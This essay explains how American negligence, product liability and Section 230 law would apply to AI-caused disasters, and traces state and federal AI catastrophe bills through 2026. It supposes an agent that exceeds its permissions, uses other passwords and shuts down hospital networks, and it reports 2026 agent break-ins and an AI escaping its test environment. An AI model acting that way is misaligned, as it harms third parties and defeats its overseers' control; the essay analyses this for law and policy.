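# Who pays for an AI disaster: the legal background and the debate in US lawmaking

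## How American law makes companies pay for harm

American lawmakers have begun to write bills about disasters in which an AI system kills many people or does billions of dollars in damage. No such disaster has happened yet, and lawmakers disagree over who should pay if one does. Some would leave the question to the courts. Others would make AI companies pay whether or not they were careless, protect companies that meet safety conditions, or cap what a company owes and require it to buy insurance. All of these plans start from tort law, which already applies to AI companies and lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury. State judges made most of this law, one case at a time, and each state has its own version.

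### A hospital shutdown, and who could sue

An invented disaster helps show how the rules work. A developer trains a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models) and sells access to it over the internet. A contractor uses the model to build an agent (a program that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision) and rents the agent to hospitals to guard their networks. In the language of AI bills, the contractor is the deployer. The agent responds to a false alarm by shutting down every system it can reach. It also uses passwords from a shared server to enter and shut down the networks of hospitals that never hired the contractor. Patient records, drug cabinets and ward monitors are unavailable across four states for three days. Sixty patients die. Hospitals cancel thousands of operations, and the clinics and laboratories that depend on them lose income.

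The patients' families are third parties because neither they nor the patients had a contract with the two companies or used the product. They could sue the developer, the contractor and perhaps any hospital that kept no paper backup of its drug charts. The hospitals that hired the contractor could sue it for breach of contract, and the contractor could then try to recover the money from the developer. Hospitals with no such contract would have to rely on tort law.

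State attorneys general could bring their own cases under consumer-protection statutes. Eight of them sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in October 2026, mainly over what they say were unfounded claims of safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints also raise the danger of "rogue" agents committing computer crimes. Iowa's complaint includes a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

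Most of the private suits would include a claim of negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. A plaintiff has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty is a legal obligation to be careful towards the person who got hurt. In most cases of physical injury, plaintiffs can easily show that it existed. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. A developer can therefore owe this duty to a patient on a ventilator who has never heard of the company.

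Breach means that the defendant fell short of reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand put the idea as an inequality in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. Suppose that a human approval step for large shutdowns would have cost the contractor $2 million a year, and would have cut the yearly chance of a $5 billion disaster by one in a thousand. The step saves $5 million a year on average, so leaving it out is careless. If it cuts the chance by only one in ten thousand, the saving falls to $500,000 and leaving it out is reasonable. The whole verdict can hang on P, and for a disaster without precedent nobody has a good estimate of P.

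Juries rarely do this calculation. Instead, they hear expert testimony and evidence of what other companies do. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat breaking a safety statute or ignoring industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. Courts usually regard compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient to avoid a finding of negligence, unless a legislature has provided otherwise.

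Causation has two parts. The family must show that the patient would have lived but for the defendant's carelessness, which may be hard when several companies' systems failed together. It must also show that the harm was foreseeable. The second part matters most when a criminal stands between the company and the victim. If a gang had directed the agent at the hospitals, the developer would argue that the gang's crime was an "intervening cause" that broke the chain of causation. According to Van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is that misuse by a third party breaks the chain only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI companies publish warnings about such misuse, so they would struggle to call it unforeseeable. But foreseeability is a loose standard. Some courts have protected gun makers even from suits over foreseeable misuse because they considered such suits bad policy,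 and states may well split over AI in the same way.

Damage, the last element, means a kind of loss that tort law recognizes. Death, bodily injury and broken property all count, but lost income without any of these usually does not. That limit has mattered a great deal for software.

A plaintiff who proves all four elements receives money, called damages. Compensatory damages cover medical bills, lost earnings, pain and, in a death case, some of what the family has lost. A jury can add punitive damages as punishment, but only for conduct much worse than ordinary carelessness, such as malice or a conscious disregard of danger. Evidence that can lead to punitive damages includes an internal memo in which an employee reports that the agent shut down test networks without permission and recommends shipping it anyway. The US Supreme Court has limited the size of these awards, holding in *State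 Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would satisfy the Constitution.

For a few activities the law imposes strict liability, which means the defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Storing explosives in a town is the standard example of such an "abnormally dangerous activity". When courts decide whether to add another, they weigh the size of the risk, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, since only a handful of firms build it and the harm could be unusually large. But they also note that courts seldom lengthen the list and typically refuse to hold a manufacturer strictly liable once a dangerous object has left its control. So a developer whose model escaped from its own laboratory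 would be more exposed to strict liability than one whose customer misused it. Developers who sell access over the internet fall somewhere between, because the model never leaves their servers. Some scholars and legislators would settle the matter by statute.

### How product liability grew out of new technology

Product liability is the part of tort law that makes sellers and makers pay for injuries from defective products. Judges developed it over about fifty years in response to mass production. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues for applying the doctrine to social media, describes the problem they faced. A villager could judge a local wheelwright's work and warn the neighbors about it, but someone who bought a factory-made car from a dealer could do neither and had no contract with the factory. The old law required "privity", a direct contract between the injured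 person and the defendant, so the factory usually escaped liability.

*MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) ended New York's rule that an injured person needed a contract with a manufacturer to sue it for negligence. Donald MacPherson was driving a Buick when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled and the car threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, had not inspected it properly, and had sold the car to a dealer rather than to MacPherson. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that Buick was still responsible. If a product is reasonably certain to endanger life when carelessly made, and its maker knows that people other than the buyer will use it, the maker owes them care. Other states followed over the next decades. Injured people still had to prove negligence, however, and a worker or driver could seldom find out what had gone wrong inside a factory.

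In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. The California Supreme Court ruled for her, inferring negligence from the explosion itself. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but thought the manufacturer should be liable even without negligence. His reasons still come up throughout the AI debate. A manufacturer can foresee and guard against hazards that the public cannot, and it can insure against the rest and spread the cost through its prices, whereas one injury may ruin the person who suffers it. Traynor's view won a majority in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), when the court held a manufacturer strictly liable for a defect in a home power tool that had thrown a piece of wood at William Greenman's head.

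The rule spread unusually fast through the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers. It publishes "Restatements", which summarize the common law for courts. They aren't binding, but courts adopt them. Under Section 402A of the Second Restatement (1965), the seller of an unreasonably dangerous defective product had to pay for physical harm even if the seller had taken "all possible care" and had no contract with the victim. The section covered users and consumers but left open whether bystanders were covered too. Courts soon extended the rule to bystanders. By the time the Florida Supreme Court did so in *West v. Caterpillar Tractor* (1976), every other state to face the question had done the same. Without that extension, patients in the hospital case would have no product claim.

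The law later moved part of the way back toward negligence. A whole line of cars built exactly as designed is much harder to call defective than a cracked bottle, because any car could be made safer at some price. The Third Restatement (1998) therefore treats a design as defective only if the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and if the product is not reasonably safe without it. That test comes close to Learned Hand's inequality. The newsletter Hyperdimensional, in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, calls the result "more like negligence rather than strict liability", correcting an earlier essay that had missed the change. States differ in how far they followed. California, for example, still lets some plaintiffs win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Treating AI "like any other product"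 would therefore be less strict than it sounds, at least where the complaint is about design.

### The three kinds of defect in an AI model

Courts sort product claims into manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn, and an AI model fits some of these better than others.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plan, like a flaw in the glass of one bottle in a million. Liability for these defects remained strict, so careful inspection is no defense. Such defects are rare in software because it copies almost perfectly, and one customer's copy of a model is normally the same as the next customer's. The hospital families could still use this theory if, for example, the developer had released a version without a safety filter that it meant to include. A more ambitious lawyer might argue that a model departs from plan in every copy if it behaves differently from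 the developer's written description of how it should behave. That would stretch the category a long way, because a model's behavior emerges from training, and nobody specifies it the way an engineer specifies the thickness of glass.

Most AI claims fit best under design defect, for which California uses two tests, according to SCOCAblog. Under the consumer-expectations test, the jury decides whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. That suits a case in which an agent deployed to protect a network switches off life-support monitors. The risk-benefit test weighs the design's benefits against its dangers, including the cost and feasibility of a safer alternative. The families' experts might propose an agent that cannot use passwords it was not given, or one that must wait for human approval before it shuts anything down. These are ordinary engineering changes to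 the software around the model, and a jury could understand them. If the fault lay in the model itself, the plaintiffs would have to propose a different way of training it and show that this would have prevented this shutdown without making the product much worse. Few people outside the leading companies could run that experiment.

A product can be defective because its maker failed to warn people about a risk. If the developer's tests had shown that its model sometimes exceeded its permissions, and the developer had not told the contractor, the families would have a claim without having to show how the model could have been trained better. They would still have to prove that a warning would have made a difference, which would be hard if the contractor never read the developer's safety documents. A clear warning to the contractor may protect the developer from liability, even though the patients,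 who bore the risk, could not have read it or acted on it.

### Why software makers mostly escaped

Bad software has cost businesses a great deal of money over the past fifty years, and its makers have rarely paid for the losses. Hyperdimensional describes an implicit "liability wall". The wall arose from how several ordinary legal rules, rather than any statute written for the purpose, happened to apply to an intangible product.

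The oldest part of this law is contract. Software companies sell their programs "as is", under terms in which the customer gives up most rights to sue. Car makers once did the same, until courts rejected such disclaimers in injury cases. Courts have mostly upheld them for software, because the customer has usually lost money or data rather than been physically injured. A contract binds only those who agree to it, so the contractor's terms might stop its own hospital customers from suing, but could not stop the other hospitals or the families.

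The economic loss rule keeps purely financial losses out of tort law. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a case about ship turbines, the US Supreme Court held that a buyer whose product damages only itself has a claim in contract but not in tort. The rule can also bar claims by strangers to the company. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, local businesses sued for lost trade. The California Supreme Court rejected their claims in 2019 because the leak had not injured them or their property. The court had a practical reason for this limit, since every large accident causes financial losses that spread with no obvious place to stop.

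This rule may matter more for AI disasters than any argument about fault. It doesn't apply to the sixty families, because death is a physical harm, but it clearly applies to the clinics and laboratories that lost three days' income. The hospitals that never hired the contractor would have to argue that scrambled records or disabled machines count as property damage, and courts have not agreed on when lost data qualifies. An AI agent could therefore do a billion dollars of harm to an economy and leave most of those who lost money with no tort claim.

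It was also unclear whether software is a product. Section 402A doesn't define the term and gives only tangible examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, but includes other things, such as electricity, when people distribute and use them in a way similar enough to tangible property. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on software and thought the most common answer was that it is a product only when it comes inside a physical one, so the code in a car's brakes would count but a word processor would not. Plaintiffs could sue for negligence instead, but lawyers have had trouble saying what standard of care a programmer must meet.

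### The chatbot rulings

The first important ruling on a chatbot came from Florida, in a case about the death of a 14-year-old boy, Sewell Setzer III. Setzer had spent months talking to AI characters on the app Character.AI, and killed himself in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google. The defendants asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the app was a service and that its output was speech under the First Amendment.

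In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) proceed. Judge Conway started from older decisions in which courts had refused to treat ideas, words and images as products, for instance when parents blamed a video game for a killing. But those courts had distinguished the ideas from the thing that delivers them. In 2022 a Florida trial court had used the same distinction to hold that the Lyft app was a product, in a suit by a man who said the app had distracted the driver who hit him. Garcia complained about what the characters said, but also that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway wrote that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects", and she therefore treated the app as a product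 for claims arising from defects in its design, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it.

Two other parts of the ruling are relevant to disasters. Conway found that the defendants owed a duty of care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. Florida's test for that duty covers any "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others", so the duty is not limited to users. She was also "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She drew on a doubt that Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised in a Supreme Court case the year before about whether any human being has chosen to express anything when a company hands a decision to a language model.

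The title of the law firm Morrison Foerster's account, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, overstates the ruling. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, because no one had yet presented evidence, and a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts. In July 2025 Conway refused to let the defendants appeal early, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), and the case ended before an ordinary appeal. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reported that the two companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle it together with other families' suits. The court then dismissed Garcia's suit, leaving 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). *Addiction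 Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, had raised the possibility that early wins of this kind give plaintiffs false hope, which the settlement leaves untested.

The question has since come up in lawsuits against OpenAI. In February 2026 a judge grouped twelve of them in San Francisco as the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In one, the parents of teenager Adam Raine argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, which repeats the consumer-expectations test almost word for word. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes their theory and several like it. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 suits by December 1. The litigation was still under way,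 and despite the name of the cases, whether ChatGPT is a product appears to be an open question.

Google and OpenAI dispute that product liability law applies to their chatbots. In a suit over a user's suicide, Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). OpenAI is making a similar argument in Florida against three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, saying that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable for a criminal's use of factual information (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The Florida suits are closer to a disaster case than the suicide suits are, because they concern violence against other people, with a criminal as the direct cause of the harm.

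Social media litigation, which is a few years ahead of AI litigation, suggests that courts may not agree on an answer. A federal court in California declined to say whether whole platforms are products. It considered them feature by feature and held that some features were enough like tangible goods to count as products. A Los Angeles County Superior Court judge rejected the product claims outright in the *Social Media Cases* (2023). SCOCAblog recounts that the judge thought product law belonged to another era and that negligence was flexible enough for the new technology. Another California court, in a case about Snapchat, called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims proceed.

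The Los Angeles plaintiffs won even though their product claims never reached the jury, which in March 2026 found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. So the product label matters less than the amount of debate about it suggests, particularly where the state's test for a design defect already resembles negligence. It matters most for manufacturing defects, for suits against sellers who did nothing careless, and in states that kept the consumer-expectations test. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* summarizes a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley that would create a federal product liability claim for AI.

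An agent that shuts down a hospital may also be an easier case than a chatbot. The Florida ruling depended on separating an app's design from the ideas it conveys, and a command that switches off a ward monitor conveys no ideas. The developer could hardly argue that the command is speech, but it could still argue that the agent is a service rather than a product.

### Section 230 and the output of AI

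Internet companies also have a statutory defense, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. It bars courts from treating a website or other online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user defames a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue the user but not Facebook. The law doesn't protect a company from claims over content that it is even partly responsible for creating or developing.

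On a plain reading, Section 230 does not cover a chatbot's answers, since the company's own model composes them. Chris Cox, who wrote the statute with Ron Wyden, agrees. Reason quotes him as saying that when ChatGPT creates content that someone later challenges as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense." Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same from the Supreme Court bench, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. The opposing argument is that a model responds to a user's prompt by recombining text that other people wrote, and that its developer cannot predict the output. The law professor Eugene Volokh has pointed out that if this argument were accepted, a person libeled by a chatbot would have nobody to sue, because no human wrote the statement.

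Trial courts have so far decided whether Section 230 protects a platform by looking at what its AI was doing. The federal court in San Francisco held in 2024 that a platform keeps its protection when it uses AI to moderate users' posts, but it has also found that AI tools that write or improve advertisements might not be protected, as Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* explains. In March 2026, one judge of that court ruled on the same day in two suits against Meta over fraudulent stock promotions. Section 230 barred the claims that Facebook's algorithms had spread the advertisements, but not the claims that its generative AI had helped write them. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the plaintiffs in the second suit lost anyway.

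A company that loses the shield can still win the case. In 2025, a Georgia court relied on ordinary tort principles to rule for OpenAI in a defamation suit over false statements by ChatGPT. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that the court gave weight to the company's warnings to users and its efforts to reduce errors. But in July 2026, a judge ordered Google to defend a similar suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

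The more useful precedent for physical disasters is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), which did not involve AI. Snapchat offered a filter that displayed how fast the user was moving, and parents sued after their sons died in a high-speed crash. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not bar the suit, because the parents were challenging the filter's design and not anything a user had published. Hyperdimensional cites the case as a finding of liability, but the court decided only that the suit could proceed. The reasoning carries over easily to the hospital case, where the families would be suing over what an agent did to a network. To invoke Section 230, the developer would first have to identify content that it had published and someone else had written.

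## How AI disasters entered American lawmaking, and why the question is new

Judges and legislators developed negligence law, product liability law and Section 230 without AI disasters in mind. Lawmakers began to treat such disasters as a separate subject in 2023. By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws about them, while Congress had held hearings and circulated drafts but enacted no such law.

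### The Senate hearings and California's vetoed bill

In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, a Senate judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman said AI could go badly wrong and asked for a federal agency to license the most capable models. Senator Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the panel, doubted that such an agency would stay independent of the industry. He suggested giving people harmed by AI a federal right to sue. Altman asked whether they couldn't already sue, and Hawley answered that no federal law guaranteed that they could. In July, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a rival developer, warned the same panel that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out a biological attack.

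That September, Hawley and the panel's Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, published a framework under which an independent body would license the developers of powerful models. Both that body and private plaintiffs could hold companies liable for harm. Congress would also make clear that Section 230 does not protect AI. The framework was a short outline that set no harm threshold and did not choose between negligence and strict liability. Most later proposals about disasters have left out the private right to sue.

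The first detailed definition of an AI disaster came from California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 to deal with what the bill called "critical harm". To qualify, an event had to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A catch-all category covered other harms of similar severity. Later laws still defined these events by their size and cause, but changed the numbers.

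The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, build a way to shut the model down completely, hire outside auditors, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harm. If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat, the state attorney general could have sought damages, including punitive damages, and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. Courts could have held affiliated companies liable if a developer had arranged its corporate structure to escape liability.

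Victims could not have sued under SB 1047, but they could have cited its duty of reasonable care in an ordinary negligence suit. Much of the fight over the bill was about that duty. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. In July 2024, Anthropic asked Wiener to remove most of the enforcement that could happen before any harm occurred, let companies design their own protocols, and hold them responsible if a careless protocol led to a catastrophe. Wiener accepted part of this advice in August, and Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

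Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected mainly to its criteria for which models to cover. They were based on size and cost, although a small specialized model might be just as dangerous, and they left out whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. Newsom thought this could give the public a false sense of security. He did not object to making developers answer for disasters, and he called for clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors.

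### Three state laws built on disclosure

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report put more weight on transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, along those lines. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it has been in force since January 2026.

SB 53 covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about in one of three ways, similar to those in SB 1047: the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. The hospital shutdown would probably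 qualify, because sixty people died and the agent broke into the networks of hospitals that had never hired the contractor. If only forty people had died or been seriously injured, whether it qualified would have depended on property damage, which might not include the income that clinics and laboratories lost.

SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. A company would have broken SB 1047 by being careless, whereas it breaks SB 53 by failing to publish its plan, misdescribing its risks or departing from the plan. A company that writes an undemanding plan and follows it may therefore comply.

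New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Sources disagree on the law's harm threshold. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives 100 people, the figure in the 2025 bill. *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) treats the definition as largely the same as California's, which would make the threshold 50. The amendments may explain the difference.

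Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, despite what Levi and colleagues call the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers. The law takes effect in January 2027, and from January 2028 large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its published framework and whether its internal controls work. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and keep the full version for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward.

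Illinois's definitions, set out in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), leave a gap in what developers must report. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer whose agent breaks into another company's network and takes its files without hurting anyone may have nothing to report, unless the agent also deceived its developer in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe. Developers have 72 hours to report a qualifying incident, as in New York, compared with 15 days in California.

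### Congress and the break-ins of 2026

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to submit advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing program before deploying them, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The bill kept federal control from their 2023 framework but dropped the private right to sue.

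In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Most of its rules on frontier models came from the states. It also proposed licensed auditors and $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body whose budget was then $15 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). In return, it would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft and that Democrats were divided between compromise and more sweeping regulation.

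After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors turned the central part of the draft into a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on July 23. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's harm threshold and divides developers into tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. A developer that has also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years must publish a safety framework and hire someone each year to check that the developer follows it. If a developer exceeds $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed "independent verification organization" must also assess, at least every six months,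 whether the framework is good enough.

A model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill thus weighs the whole model's benefits against the risk, whereas Learned Hand's similar inequality weighs the cost of one precaution. Suppose that a model is worth $100 billion to the economy and carries a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $10 billion. Read literally, the bill would let the model pass even if a $50 million safeguard could halve the risk. Under Hand's test, leaving out that safeguard would be plainly careless, since the safeguard would reduce the expected loss by $5 billion.

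The bill would also create preventive powers that the state laws lack. The secretary of commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Developers would also have to report more incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm, so losing control of a model would count as one. The AI Kill Switch Act, also from July, is another proposal for preventing disasters.

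By then lawmakers could point to real incidents. In the summer and fall of 2026, several leading developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' computers, often during security tests. Rep. Lori Trahan's office announced the FRONTIER Act the same week an AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment. A statement in the announcement called the breakout "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors." In August, a release collected by Capitol Releases urged Congress to act "before the next major incident." Both still proposed disclosure and oversight as the remedy.

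The break-ins also made liability easier to picture. The organizations affected had no relationship with the developer. The agents were working for the company that built them, in its own tests, so no customer or criminal was involved in causing the damage. A reporting rule would have revealed such an incident sooner, but it would not have covered the cost of cleaning up a network. Iowa's suit against OpenAI already included a count over the testing of agents, and the suicide cases had been pushing legislators toward liability for other reasons. The break-ins were therefore one of several causes, and their influence shows mainly in the timing of what followed.

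In September, senators discussed putting a duty of care for AI developers into federal law. Plaintiffs suing for negligence would then not have to establish that developers owed a duty, but they would still have to prove breach and causation. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before, but no quick path to a law. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed a framework for "catastrophic" risks. The same day, a House Democrat released draft legislation that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

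A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress also leaked in October. It would let the government block a model only if it persuaded a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage that would have overridden some state laws. That month, Democratic leaders of House committees asked five AI companies to report cases in which their systems had acted in ways their designers did not intend.

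Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported that they planned bills requiring independent tests of advanced models and clarifying when companies are liable for harm. Trahan intends to pursue both. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thought a law was more likely than people expected. He reasoned that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition, or Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year.

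None of the federal proposals had become law by early December. Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19 and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) described AI bills waiting in committee and a new House caucus on AI safety. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

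### Who would receive the money

The table compares the texts with enough detail to set side by side.

| Text and status in December 2026 | Harm threshold | Whom it covers | Main penalties | New right for victims to sue developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed in 2024) | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, plus damages | No |
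| SB 53, California (in force) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties start at $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE Act, New York (signed; main duties start in 2027) | 50 or 100 people (accounts differ), or $1 billion | Similar to California | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
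| SB 315, Illinois (takes effect January 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million | No, the law rules it out expressly |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (not passed) | No figure | Developers of systems above 10^26 operations | At least $1 million a day | No |
| Great American AI Act (draft; core reworked into the FRONTIER Act) | Close to California's, but not limited to one incident | Developers above 10^26 operations and $50 million in revenue | $1 million per violation per day | No |
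| FRONTIER Act (not passed; revision under way) | Same numbers as California | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger ones | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | No |

None of these texts would give a victim a new claim against a developer. The penalties would go to governments, and most are small compared with the harm the texts describe. A $1 million fine is one thousandth of the damage from a $1 billion disaster. Daily penalties could add up to much more, but they depend on how long a company breaks a rule, not how much damage it does. SB 1047 came closest to providing compensation, because it would have let the attorney general seek damages in court.

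The emphasis on disclosure and prevention is also common in other countries. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares American and foreign rules for frontier AI and finds four common elements: a safety framework, transparency, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Compensation is not among them. Starting with prevention makes sense, since no payment makes up for thousands of deaths. These laws also require much less of a company than paying for every disaster would, which probably made them easier to pass.

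Victims could still benefit from these laws indirectly. Suppose the developer had promised in its published framework that a human would approve large shutdowns, but its auditor found that engineers often switched off the approval step. The hospital families' lawyers would want that audit report more than almost any other document, and Illinois law would require the developer to keep it. They could also use the broken promise as evidence of carelessness. A missed filing deadline would help them much less, because they would have to show that it contributed to the deaths. The families could not sue under the Illinois law itself, so they would still have to bring an ordinary negligence or product liability claim.

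The FRONTIER Act would leave victims worse off in one respect, because it would give licensed verification organizations immunity from claims over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary civil case. As a matter of law, an organization that followed the rules could not be found to have committed willful misconduct. Clinics that lost only money could not sue the organization. The protection is probably there because few firms would agree to assess a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them, but it leaves victims with one fewer defendant to sue when the developer may be unable to pay in full.

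Other proposals do address who pays. The AI LEAD Act, Durbin and Hawley's product liability bill, would strengthen victims' claims against AI companies. So would the CLAIM Act and a bill Hawley wrote with Senator Chris Murphy. Illinois's SB 3444 and the federal RISE Act would instead protect developers that meet certain conditions. None had become law by December 2026.

### What makes the question new

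American lawmakers and courts have faced each of the main difficulties before. Congress arranged insurance for nuclear power in 1957, when the industry had almost no accident record, and courts have long dealt with products that criminals misuse. Frontier AI combines these difficulties, and the uses of a general-purpose model are harder to predict than those of a reactor.

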